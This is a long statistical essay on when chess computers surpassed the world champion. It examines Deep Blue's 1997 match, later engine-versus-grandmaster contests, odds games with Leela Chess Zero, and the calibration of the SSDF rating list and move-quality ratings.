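Research is divided on whether losing one game affects a player's result in the next. Wilson found that in modern title matches the winner of one game won 15% of the next games and lost 19%, a difference well within chance. Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, examined hundreds of thousands of online games and saw little sign of a consistent effect, though some individuals may have one. Those games lasted a few minutes each and usually followed one another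 immediately, so the players' situation was very different from that of someone with two days to brood over having resigned a drawn position.

*Cognitive performance in competitive environments* (González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, 2016) provides evidence that having White in the first game helps a player win the match. It covers 197 matches between players rated above 2500 and within 100 points of each other. The player who started with White won 57% of the matches, and 67% of those in the world championship cycle, even though lots decided who started and both players had White equally often. The paper's explanation is that this player is more likely to take the lead, and that trailing makes people play worse. The overall figure is barely significant at the 5% level, so it deserves some caution. The study excluded matches against computers, where only one side can be discouraged. In New York,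 Kasparov had White first and took the lead, but he lost it the next day.

A modest effect of this kind would change the odds a good deal. Suppose a machine was exactly as strong as Kasparov, but after his first loss he played 100 points below his strength for the rest of the match. In the coin model, the machine would then win 57% of six-game matches instead of 39%. The 100-point drop is only an illustration, but it shows how a match can overstate a machine's strength if losing makes the human play worse and doesn't affect the machine.

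The team could change the program between games, so the 58 points may also be an average over several versions and may not be accurate for any one of them. More games would not solve this problem unless the program stayed the same.

Colour barely affects the odds of winning the match. Berg found that having White is worth about 35 Elo points, but each side had White three times. Including this advantage in the model changes the chance that one of two equal players wins the match by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

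### What people believed beforehand

A margin of error leaves out what was known about the players before the six games. Most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points, and Bayes' rule shows how far the result should have changed their minds. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by how many times more likely the evidence is if that claim is true than if its rival is.

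We can compare two cases, one in which Deep Blue was 100 points stronger than Kasparov and one in which it was 100 points weaker. In the coin model, Deep Blue wins each half-point with probability 0.64 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, a ratio of 1.78. It took seven of the twelve half-points and Kasparov took five. Five on each side cancel out, leaving Deep Blue two ahead, so the final score was about three times as likely (1.78 squared, or 3.16) in the first case as in the second.

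Someone who had given the machine one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, should have moved to odds of 3.16 to 4, a probability of 44%. Someone who had thought the two claims equally likely should have ended at 76%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same six games and still disagreed about who was probably better. The doubts of Schaeffer and Plaat therefore look reasonable for people who had started out as sceptical as most experts.

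Levy (1997), who won the 1968 bet, also extrapolated from the machine's search speed and the yearly improvement of engines, and concluded that Deep Blue belonged in the world's top four with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. This conclusion suits the evidence because it doesn't require Deep Blue to be better than Kasparov. The six games alone would not quite support even that, since the bottom of the 95% range, 2680, is below Anand's rating of 2725 when he played for the title in 1995.

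### Who won and who is stronger

A good reply to all of this is that chess champions have never had to provide statistical proof. Wilson calculated how often two equal players would produce a result at least as one-sided as those of some famous title matches. The same calculation for Deep Blue uses the coin model.

| Match | Winner's score | Equals would do this or better |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer v. Spassky, 1972 (without the forfeited game) | 12½–7½ | 8% |
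| Alekhine v. Euwe, 1937 | 15½–9½ | 11% |
| Botvinnik v. Tal, 1961 | 13–8 | 17% |
| Alekhine v. Capablanca, 1927 | 18½–15½ | 63% |
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 77% |
| Euwe v. Alekhine, 1935 | 15½–14½ | 88% |

Euwe was world champion all the same. None of Kasparov's match wins over Karpov passes the test either. If those results made him champion, there seems to be little reason to require a machine to win by more.

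This reply relies on a sporting criterion, which is who won under terms that both sides accepted. A statistical criterion is whether the results are good evidence that one side is stronger. John McCarthy, who had lost the 1968 bet to Levy, called the 1997 win "a major sporting event" in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in Science. IBM has since called it a "resounding victory", which is too strong for a one-point margin even by the sporting criterion. Frederic Friedel, who helped Kasparov in New York, recalled in ChessBase's *25 years later* that Kasparov did not believe a stronger player had beaten him, a belief that could be correct even if he lost fairly.

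The sporting criterion has advantages. It gives an exact date and doesn't require agreement on draw rates or prior odds. It also treats Kasparov's state of mind as his own responsibility, as chess always has. Short matches may also be less arbitrary than the figures suggest. In another article, ChessBase compared the results of 43 title matches with the scores after twelve games and counted only four that might have ended differently. However, its list contains five, and six of the 43 matches never went beyond twelve games. The comparison also overstates how reliable short matches are, because the first twelve games are part of the longer match whose result they are supposed to predict.

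The comparison with titles fails because a later match can return a title to its previous holder but can't undo a milestone. Euwe may have been lucky in 1935, but Alekhine took the title back two years later. Champions also have tournament results to support them, and Wilson relies on those, together with Kasparov's two decades at the top of the rating list, to conclude that Kasparov really was the best. Deep Blue had no such record.

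Counting the first match win as the milestone therefore favors a player who makes repeated attempts. If two equal players play two six-game matches, each has a 62% chance of winning at least one. For a player rated 100 points lower, the chance is 18%, nearly double that for a single match. Ciarrochi warns engine testers about the same problem and says they must choose the number of games in advance, not stop when their engine happens to be ahead. IBM broke no rules by stopping once it had won, but ending a series of challenges at the first win tends to date the milestone too early.

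## Later matches and the move to ordinary computers

IBM would not play again, so further evidence had to come from other engines. Between July 2000 and December 2006, engines met leading grandmasters in eight contests. Each one repeated the 1997 experiment with something changed: the engine, the opponent, the computer or the rules. ("Deep" in an engine's name marks a version written for several processors.)

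| Date | Contest | Hardware | Conditions | Engines' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Deep Junior at Dortmund | Multiprocessor computer | Tournament, one game against each of nine grandmasters | 4½–4½ |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik, Bahrain | Eight-processor Compaq, 3.5 million positions a second | Frozen program, practice copy, adjournments | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior v. Kasparov, New York | Commercial computer, 3 million positions a second | Program could change between games | 3–3 |
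| November 2003 | X3D Fritz v. Kasparov | Commercial computer | Virtual board, 3D glasses, spoken moves | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Hydra, Junior and Fritz v. Ponomariov, Topalov and Karjakin, Bilbao | Special machine, four-processor computer and laptop | Team event, 12 games | 8½–3½ |
| June 2005 | Hydra v. Adams | Special machine, 64 processors | Six games | 5½–½ |
| November 2005 | Hydra, Junior and Fritz v. Khalifman, Ponomariov and Kasimdzhanov, Bilbao | Special machine for Hydra, commercial computers for the others | Team event, 12 games | 8–4 |
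| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik, Bonn | Two Intel Xeon processors, 8 to 9.5 million positions a second | Nearly frozen program, practice copy, sight of the opening book | 4–2 |

### From level scores to clear wins

At Dortmund, Deep Junior entered a normal grandmaster tournament, as Kasparov had demanded of Deep Blue. It beat Robert Hübner and Peter Leko, lost to Kramnik and Jeroen Piket, and drew the other five games, including those with Anand and Adams. Because it scored exactly half the points, its performance rating of 2703 is the average rating of its opponents. Over nine games the margin of error is about 160 points either way. Deep Blue's performance in New York had been 2877, so the best estimate for a commercial engine three years later was a good deal lower. But Dortmund provided results against players of many different styles, which Schaeffer and Plaat had found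 lacking in 1997.

The next three matches were all ties. One was against Kramnik, who was now champion, and two were against Kasparov, who still led the rating list. Each side won four of the 18 games, and the other ten were draws. If the different engines count as one player, these results put it within about 110 rating points of the two men, above or below.

From October 2004 the scores strongly favored the engines. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) identified the first Bilbao event as the turning point. In the last four contests, engines won 18 games, drew 16 and lost two, taking 72% of the points. That score corresponds to a lead of 166 Elo points, with a 95% range from about 90 to 260.

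The engines held that lead over opponents who were mostly weaker than the champion. The three grandmasters at Bilbao in 2004 had an average rating of 2681. If the opponents in all four contests averaged roughly 2700, the engines played at about 2870, slightly above Kasparov's record of 2851, though the bottom of the range, 2790, is below it.

Of the three matches and team events that engines won before Bonn, only Hydra's 5½–½ win over Adams was against a single player. Fewer than 1% of six-game matches between equal players would be at least that one-sided. But Adams was ranked seventh in the world, and critics said he had prepared less thoroughly than Kasparov and Kramnik. Kramnik was world champion when he lost 4–2 in Bonn, but 39% of six-game matches between equal players would be at least as one-sided as that.

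### The terms Kramnik played under

The organizers of these matches knew what Kasparov had complained about in 1997, and their rules took up his complaints to different degrees.

| Complaint in 1997 | Kramnik, 2002 | Kasparov, early 2003 | Kramnik, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games by the machine to study | Copy of the program | Copy at most six months old | Final version due eight weeks ahead |
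| Team could change the program between games | Opening book only | Any change allowed | Opening book and bug fixes |
| No prompt access to the logs | Arbiter could test the program on set positions | Log and program to the arbiter after each game | Printout to Kramnik's team after each game |
| Opponent ran the event | Company with rights to Kramnik's matches | FIDE appointed the arbiter | Promoter who was a friend of Kramnik |

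Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002) describes the Bahrain rules as heavily in Kramnik's favour. Frans Morsch, Fritz's programmer, had to freeze his code several months before the match. Kramnik practised against a copy and could train on the same eight-processor hardware that Fritz would use. If a game reached move 56, he could adjourn until the next day and use Fritz itself overnight to see how it would answer his plans.

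The Bonn rules, which ChessPro's *Kramnik* prints in full, required ChessBase, Fritz's publisher, to hand over the final version by 1 October. After that the programmers could fix bugs but not add chess knowledge, and they had to report every fix in writing and demonstrate its effect. The rule was looser than it sounds, because "obvious positional errors" counted as bugs. Kramnik could adjourn here too, and the rules did not forbid him to consult an engine overnight.

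Kramnik could also see Fritz's opening book during play. While Fritz played moves from the book, a second screen showed him the available moves, how grandmasters had scored with them and how strongly Fritz's team had weighted each one. The arbiter switched the screen off when Fritz began to calculate. Kramnik's team also had the book beforehand. Under these terms, Kasparov could have looked up whether Deep Blue's book contained the knight sacrifice that decided the last game in 1997.

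A frozen engine tends to repeat its moves when a position recurs, so a player who has beaten it at home can try to win the same game again in the match. This objection appeared on Kasparov's website in 2001, and Laight (2001) reposted the organizers' answer in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*. After each game, the team could add up to five moves by each side to the book and change which of the existing lines Fritz preferred. The Bonn rules kept this arrangement. They also let the team conceal the size of Fritz's hash table, its store of positions already examined, because the size slightly affects which moves an engine chooses.

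In Bahrain, Kramnik led 3–1 at half-time after winning two games with anti-computer play. In *20 years ago*, a memoir of the match, the German chess journalist Kohlmeyer (2022) says that the team programmed Fritz better during the rest days and that the early queen exchanges then stopped. If the code was frozen, the team presumably changed only the choice of openings, which the exception for opening books would have allowed.

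When Kasparov played Deep Junior, he asked for none of Kramnik's advantages. Levy worked out the rules, which ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) printed. They allowed Junior's team to change anything between games, but dealt more thoroughly with Kasparov's suspicion that people had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. The computer had to be on site with no outside connection. After each game, the operator had to give the arbiter a log of every stage of the search and a copy of the program, so that officials could recreate a disputed position. Amir Ban, one of Junior's two programmers, had argued with Hsu about what Deep Blue's sparse logs meant.

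Kramnik's tie is better evidence of the engine's strength than a tie on equal terms would have been, because he could practice beforehand against the program he would play. But Kasparov also tied, without the same help, so either the concessions helped Kramnik less than they seemed to or the matches were too short to show their effect.

Meanwhile, the organizers' interests had shifted towards the human player. Kohlmeyer reports that the Einstein Group, which marketed the Bahrain match, had bought the rights to Kramnik's chess activities. Josef Resch, who initiated and organized the Bonn match, was a friend of Kramnik's.

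The organizers also did not necessarily pick the strongest engine. When negotiations for the Bahrain match began in 2000, Shredder was the reigning computer champion, but the promoter held a qualifying match between Fritz and Junior and left out many strong programs. Fritz trailed 0–5 before levelling the score and winning a play-off. In 2006, Fritz's team skipped the latest computer tournaments to prepare for Kramnik. If a better engine was available in either year, these results understate what engines could do.

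### The mate in one

In the second game at Bonn, Kramnik played Black and pressed for a win until the position levelled out around move 34. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, recalls that Fritz's screen showed a forced draw. Kramnik thought for a few minutes, moved his queen to e3 to offer an exchange, and got up to leave the stage. Fritz replied with queen to h7, checkmate. Mathias Feist, who was operating the engine, kept glancing between the board and the screen because he thought he had entered a move wrongly.

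Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line well in advance, then rechecked it, and that he had never overlooked a mate in one before. The pattern is unusual because the knight protecting the queen stood on f8, deep in Black's position. A grandmaster commentating for the audience also missed the mate and began to discuss White's options.

If Kramnik had drawn that game and nothing else had changed, Fritz would have won 3½–2½, the same margin as Deep Blue's. The last game would probably have changed too, because Kramnik was a point behind and needed to win it. Playing Black, he abandoned the quiet positions he had been aiming for and chose the sharper Sicilian Defence, and Fritz won easily. A sceptic could therefore blame both losses on one freak oversight. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan also believed Kramnik had missed a simple win in the first game, although Fritz's team thought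 that game was level throughout.

The Washington Times (2006) rejected this argument. Its chess column held that Fritz outplayed Kramnik in the last game, and that Kramnik had only drawn even when he played almost perfectly, while Fritz punished every mistake he made.

The earlier matches support the column. In Bahrain, Kramnik blundered a piece in the fifth game. In the sixth, he sacrificed a piece for an attack that failed, then resigned a position that later analysis suggests he could have held, much as Kasparov had in 1997. Kasparov lost a game to X3D Fritz because of what he called his only mistake. In his last game against Deep Junior, he had a decent position but offered a draw because he was afraid of blundering.

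Serious mistakes by the human side were not unusual, although overlooking a mate in one was. Such mistakes count toward a player's measured strength because a rating averages over all games, including the spoiled ones. It is reasonable to ask how well the champion plays on a good day, without those mistakes, but a match between the two sides doesn't settle that question.

### The last human win

Ponomariov beat Fritz at Bilbao on 21 November 2005, in what is widely described as the last win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. Levy (2005), who was the arbiter, writes in *Bilbao*, his report on that day's round, that Ponomariov blundered first and the engine then blundered too.

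Whether it was the last such win is harder to confirm. In the six games that remained at Bilbao and the six at Bonn, the grandmasters drew eight and lost four. They came close to winning once, when Junior suddenly played for a win in a dull final-round game against Ponomariov and almost lost, according to ChessBase's *8:4 final score for the machines* (2005). In 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov played two games against Rybka on even terms, drawing one and losing the other.

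These 14 games are a small sample on which to base a claim. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would still win none of the 14 about 23% of the time. Engines also played in a few human tournaments that received less attention, so a human win there could easily have gone unnoticed. The Chess Programming Wiki lists Zap!Chess, the commercial version of the 2005 computer champion, at one such event in Argentina in 2006.

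"Last known win" is therefore the safer wording, and it should cover only games in which neither side had a handicap, since people have beaten engines in slow games at odds as recently as November 2025. The absence of later wins is also partly due to leading players no longer meeting engines on even terms in major matches after Bonn. Monty Newborn, who had been in charge of the umpires in 1997, said "the science is done" and saw nothing to gain from another match.

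### A phone in Buenos Aires

In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won the Mercosur Cup, a grandmaster tournament in Buenos Aires, with nine wins and a draw. It ran on an HTC Touch HD, a mobile phone with a 528 MHz processor, and examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

Sources disagree about its performance rating. The Chess Programming Wiki gives 2898, while *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by HIARCS, which makes the engine inside Pocket Fritz, gives 2938. Both figures probably come from the same results, calculated in different ways. For a score of 95%, FIDE's table adds 470 points to the opponents' average rating, and the Elo formula adds 511. With an average of about 2427, the two methods give almost exactly the two published numbers.

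Both numbers are higher than Deep Blue's 2877 in New York, but if Pocket Fritz had drawn one more of its games, FIDE's table would have put it at about 2794. The previous version had won the same event a year earlier with six wins and four draws, a performance of 2690. *Pocket Fritz 4 imbatible para los humanos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, compared the phone to one of the world's 50 best players. This reading of the result is more cautious and more believable, and it leaves open whether the phone would have beaten the champion.

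Even on that reading, software had improved enormously. Deep Blue's 10,000-fold speed advantage over the phone amounts to about 13 doublings. At 70 Elo points per doubling, a low estimate for engines of that period, it should have added more than 900 points. If the phone played at roughly Deep Blue's level, better programming had made up nearly all of that difference. This estimate is rough, because engines count positions differently and each doubling adds less at high speeds.

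### Games at odds

Once engines were winning most even games, the results gave little indication of how far ahead they were. Odds games measure this better. The engine starts with less material, and the size of the handicap needed to level the results indicates its lead.

The engine Rybka began playing grandmasters at odds in 2007. Its strongest opponent was Milov, who was ranked 28th in the world when they met in September 2008. He won 1½–½ at pawn and move, in which the engine plays Black and starts without a pawn. He also won 2½–1½ at exchange odds, in which it gives up a rook for a knight or bishop. Rybka won the two even games 1½–½. On this small sample, Rybka's advantage over Milov was worth less than a pawn.

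Twelve years later, starting without a knight was still far too large a handicap for an engine. David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat Komodo 5–1 with that advantage in 2020, although most commentators had expected Komodo to win. The results since 2024 come from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network.

| Date | Leela's opponent | Leela gives | Time for the human | Leela's score |
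|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast, mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast, mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 8½–½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
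| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Against Navara, the developers used a regular network with a setting called contempt, which makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker and so avoid simplifying the game. By December they had a network trained for odds games. With the same piece missing, Leela went from about 150 rating points below a grandmaster to about 130 above in nine months.

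Benjamin, who had trained Deep Blue for IBM, then played the first match at knight odds with slow time limits. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds versions on his home computers, in a forum exchange with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Leela took only a second or two over each move. Kaufman reported that Caruana, the world number two, lost 8½–½ at blitz the next day. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reported that Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and did somewhat better at rook odds.

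The Jerusalem event of November 2025 tested rook odds at a classical time limit. It offered prize money, and the players gathered at a chess club to rule out cheating. Leela, playing at blitz speed and without a rook, won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives it a performance rating of 2321, about the standard of a FIDE master. Every human winner scored at least 97% on an engine-based measure of accuracy, and some players who scored above 90% still lost. From these games and others, the project estimates that a classical match at rook odds would be fair against a human rated about 2400, and one at knight odds against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

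Computers can give even larger handicaps in blitz. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz, came out ahead.

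These handicaps do not convert neatly into Elo points, partly because the time control matters a great deal. At rook odds, the project estimates a difference of about 600 points between human play at blitz and at classical speed. The odds networks are also good at complicating lost positions until a person makes a mistake, a skill that an engine's rating from even games does not measure. The slow games still give a usable comparison. In 2008 Milov, rated 2705, could beat Rybka when it gave him a pawn. By 2025, a grandmaster rated about 100 points lower than Milov had been was estimated to need a knight for an even match.

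### One machine or anyone's computer

Deep Blue was a single machine that IBM neither sold nor lent. Its win showed that one computer could beat the world champion. The broader claim that computers are better at chess also covers the affordable computers people own, and it became true years later.

The later matches suggest that special hardware mattered less than the program. At Bilbao in 2004, Hydra ran on a purpose-built 16-processor machine in Abu Dhabi, Junior on a four-processor computer in England, and Fritz on an ordinary laptop. ChessBase's *Man vs Machine World Team Championship* reports that Hydra and Fritz each scored 3½ out of 4, and Junior scored 1½. Fritz had slightly easier opponents, since it played Karjakin, the lowest-rated of the three human players, twice.

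Something similar had happened by accident in Bahrain, where Fritz's computer stopped working during the fourth game. When play resumed after 15 minutes, the engine was using one of its eight processors. Kohlmeyer writes that one processor was enough for Fritz to draw despite being a pawn down.

Using ordinary computers also made the fairer terms possible. ChessBase could give Kramnik a copy of Fritz more easily than IBM could have given Kasparov a second Deep Blue, because Fritz ran on computers Kramnik could get. The Bahrain organizers pointed out that he could rent or buy the same kind of machine, or let a slower one run longer on each move.

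The date when ordinary computers caught up with the champion depends on what counts as ordinary. The eight-processor Compaq of 2002 was for sale, but few people had one at home. If a computer that a company could order counts, engines had drawn level with the champion by October 2002 and beaten him by December 2006, nearly ten years after Deep Blue did. For laptops, the best early evidence is Fritz's four games at Bilbao in 2004, none of them against the champion. For phones, it is the Buenos Aires tournament of 2009, which had no player of the champion's class.

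Chess computers became cheaper as well as smaller. In 2001 the Bahrain organizers joked that nobody could buy a Vladimir Kramnik for under £50, implying that a copy of Fritz would cost about that much. In July 2005, ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* claimed that a program from a CD, running on off-the-shelf hardware, would win any regular tournament. ChessBase sold such programs, and one event in Argentina was not enough to support the claim. Twenty years later, Kaufman's home computer played up to 12 of the Jerusalem games at once on a single graphics card, a rook down in each.

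## Rating lists and move-by-move analysis

Engines and champions rarely played each other, and their major matches stopped in 2006. But engines kept playing one another, and the moves of the old games can still be checked. Rating lists are based on thousands of games between engines, and people compare the resulting ratings with human ones. Move-by-move analysis ignores results and uses a strong engine to grade each move. The dates 2005 and 2006 both come from one rating list.

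### How the Swedish list works

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, known by its Swedish initials SSDF, began rating engines in 1984. In an FAQ from about 1995, SSDF explained that its members tested engines at home on their own computers. The engines played at 40 moves in two hours, the classical speed of Kasparov's matches, and usually met in 20-game matches. SSDF refused results from anyone with a commercial interest. Each engine faced a range of opponents, including old programs, because programmers tended to tune their opening books against current rivals. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games, one of whom contributed 5,770.

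SSDF calculated each rating from an engine's score and the average rating of its opponents, using Elo's formulas, and published it with a 95% range. Genius 3.0, on a 90 MHz Pentium, was rated 2440, with a range of 2391 to 2494. SSDF warned that in a list of 60 engines, the true ratings of about three would lie outside their ranges, and nobody could know which three. In one early case, Mephisto Polgar was rated 2057 ± 57 after 94 games but 1973 ± 17 after 1,693.

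Samples of this size overcome the objection that six games prove little. But they include only games between engines, so they cannot establish the list's overall level. To set that level, SSDF used several hundred games between engines and people in serious Swedish tournaments. It estimated that American ratings were about 150 points above Swedish ones. In 1978, Levy had put American ratings about 150 points above international ones, so the Swedish and international scales were probably close.

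SSDF could test only machines that its members could buy or borrow. It had no entry for the TASC R30, an expensive chess computer, because nobody would lend it one, and Deep Blue was even harder to get. The list therefore shows when ordinary computers overtook people, which could have happened years after a special machine did. At the end of 1997, HIARCS 6.0 on a 200 MHz Pentium led the list with a rating of 2418, about 400 points below Kasparov's.

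### Three dates from one list

AI Impacts chose 2006 because Rybka 1.2's rating of 2902 was higher than Kasparov's peak of 2851. It was also higher than the later human record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in May 2014, so either record gives the same date. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 blog post on how engines perform with less computing power, used the same list and reported that Shredder 9 "surpassed human levels" by 2005. Shredder 9 was rated 2808, 43 points below Kasparov's peak, so "human levels" must mean something lower than the record.

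A comparison with the reigning champion gives an earlier date. Kramnik was rated 2770 when he defended the classical title in 2004, according to Regan's table of title matches, and Shredder 8.0 led the list at the end of that year with 2800. The list supports either date, depending on whether computers are compared with the reigning champion (2004) or with the highest rating any person had achieved (2006).

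Another AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates superhuman chess AI to Deep Blue's win in 1997. AI Impacts cites only a Reddit discussion for its argument that the win did not imply a higher rating than Kasparov's, but the small number of games in the match, six, supports that argument.

### The link between engines and people

These dates depend more on the overall level of the list's ratings than on the number of games. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records seven changes to that level, all downward. SSDF lowered the list six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total. It subtracted another 100 points in 2000 because the top engines were rated too high compared with people.

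The next table shows how much this matters. It adds 100 points to the leaders' ratings, as if SSDF had not made the cut in 2000, or subtracts 100, as if the cut had been twice as large.

| End of year | Leading engine | Rating | 100 higher | 100 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2709 | 2809 | 2609 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | 2759 | 2859 | 2659 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2791 | 2891 | 2691 |
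| 2004 | Shredder 8.0 | 2800 | 2900 | 2700 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | 2908 | 2708 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 3002 | 2802 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 3035 | 2835 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 3338 | 3138 |

Engines passed Kasparov's 2851 in 2002 on the higher scale and in 2008 on the lower one. The list needed a 100-point correction in 2000, so it could plausibly be off by that much in either direction.

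Seven corrections in the same direction also suggest a systematic fault. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, offered an explanation on a computer chess forum. Engines at the time had similar strengths, such as short tactics and tuned opening books, and were similarly weak in strategy. An engine that calculated slightly better than another could therefore beat it regularly, but the improvement helped less against people. If so, the list rated the best engines too high and the worst too low, and lowering every rating by the same amount could not fix this.

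Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between engines. With 250, a score of 64% would mean a lead of about 62 points instead of 100. In a 2020 forum exchange with Kaufman, *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, another participant thought that engine lists stretched rating differences by a factor of 1.5 between 2600 and 3500. If the Swedish list did the same, and was accurate at 2600, Rybka's rating would fall from 2902 to about 2800 and the crossing would move to 2008. These are forum estimates, and the second was for a different list, but they show that the Swedish list could be wrong about the top engines even if its average level was right.

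SSDF wrote in about 1995 that meaningful games against people were becoming harder to arrange as programs improved. The engines used to date when computers surpassed the world champion therefore had the least evidence from games against people behind their ratings.

### Checking the list against human games

Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, found that an engine's games against people were twice as informative about its strength as its games against other engines, and he gave them more weight. In August 2003, Sonas (2003) rated Junior at about 2800 and Shredder, Fritz and The King between 2700 and 2720 in *Computers vs computers and humans*. The Swedish list had Shredder at 2791 at the end of that year, about 70 to 90 points above his estimate. If Rybka's rating was too high by the same amount, it passed Kasparov's peak in 2007 or 2008 rather than in 2006.

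Sonas's figures also had a problem, because an engine's performance rating depended on the strength of its opponents. Shredder had just scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. In one, its opponents averaged 2445 and its performance rating was about 2740. In the other, both figures were 120 points lower. Sonas found signs that the best engines did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them, and better than expected against players above 2600. Shredder's opponents had been almost 300 points weaker than Junior's, so Sonas may have underestimated how Shredder would do against a champion.

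Chrilly Donninger, who wrote the engine Brutus, replied to Sonas two days later. The title of Donninger (2003), *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, raises the same difficulty from the human side. Kasparov earned his rating against people and might have played better or worse against engines. Even a perfect conversion between the two scales would predict only an engine's results against opponents in general.

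In autumn 2003, Sonas still doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the best players (*Man vs Machine*, October 2003) and questioned the high ratings on the Swedish list (*Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, November 2003). The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 made this scepticism reasonable, but engines began winning clearly a year later.

The contests from 2004 to 2006 are the best check on the Swedish (SSDF) rating list, because engines played grandmasters in all of them. The engines performed at about 2870, while the top rating on the list rose from 2800 to 2902. The match figure has a margin of error of about 80 points or more, and some of the engines ran on much faster machines than SSDF used. Still, the figures are close enough that the list was probably not wrong by 200 points.

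### Old computers and the final list

A faster test computer could have made the date earlier. Every program that led the list from 2001 to 2007 ran on a 1200 MHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory, although faster machines had come on sale during that time. SSDF had found that doubling the speed added about 70 points. At that rate, Shredder 9 would have been rated about 2878 in 2005 on a computer twice as fast, enough to pass Kasparov's peak a year before Rybka did.

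SSDF changed to a faster computer in 2008, and the leader's rating rose by 303 points in a year. AI Impacts attributes the jump partly to the new machine and partly to better software. An average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. From 1984 to 2020 the leader gained an average of 54 points a year, so an error of 50 points in the link would usually shift the date by about a year.

SSDF's last list, dated 31 December 2023, covered 164,540 games by 440 computers. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) ranks Leela Chess Zero first with 3586 after 600 games and Stockfish 16 second with 3582 after 200. The difference is well within their margins of error, which were about 30 and 50 points. Leela had been the first engine rated above 3600, with 3610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), but its rating fell as it played more. Volunteers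 still maintain other lists, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) announced a recent update of one of them.

The final rating of 3586 is 704 points above Carlsen's record. Taken literally, that gap means a person at his peak strength would score fewer than two points in 100 games. No one has tested this, and the real gap may be smaller if engine lists exaggerate rating differences, but no proposed correction comes close to removing 700 points. Computers have certainly passed the human champion, though the uncertain link between engine and human ratings leaves the date in doubt by several years.

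### How to rate a move

A move-quality rating estimates a player's strength from the moves they play. It doesn't require games between engines and people, so in principle it could place both on one scale. It also works for players who died a century ago.

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko applied move-by-move analysis to the world champions in 2006. They had the engine Crafty look 12 steps ahead in each position and measured how much worse the champion's move was than Crafty's choice, adjusting for the position's complexity. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, objected that Crafty was no longer among the best engines, that 12 steps was not deep, and that the study looked at only two moves in each position. Looking at more moves matters because picking the fifth of five about equally good moves is not a mistake, while finding the only good move is better evidence of a player's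 skill.

Their own method, which Regan extended in 2012, takes all the reasonable moves into account:

1. Rybka 3 looks 13 steps ahead and scores up to 50 moves in each position. The analysis leaves out the first eight moves of a game, repeated positions and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.
2. Each move gets a loss, δ, compared with the best one. The method counts a loss for less when the position is already lopsided, because people then take less care over small differences. Going from level to half a pawn behind counts as 0.41, but going from two pawns ahead to one and a half counts as 0.18.
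3. A formula predicts how often a player will choose each move. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, then a move with loss δ has the probability p = p₀^(e^((δ/s)^c)), and all the probabilities must add up to 1. The number s is the player's sensitivity, and a smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences. The number c is consistency, and a larger c means fewer really bad moves.
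4. A computer finds the values of s and c that best fit the moves the player actually chose.
5. It applies these values to a fixed set of positions from the championship events of 2005 to 2007 and calculates the average error the player would make there, AE. Every player in effect takes the same test.
6. A straight line, fitted to games by players rated 2200 to 2700, converts the error into a rating: IPR = 3571 − 15413 × AE. (IPR stands for Intrinsic Performance Rating.)

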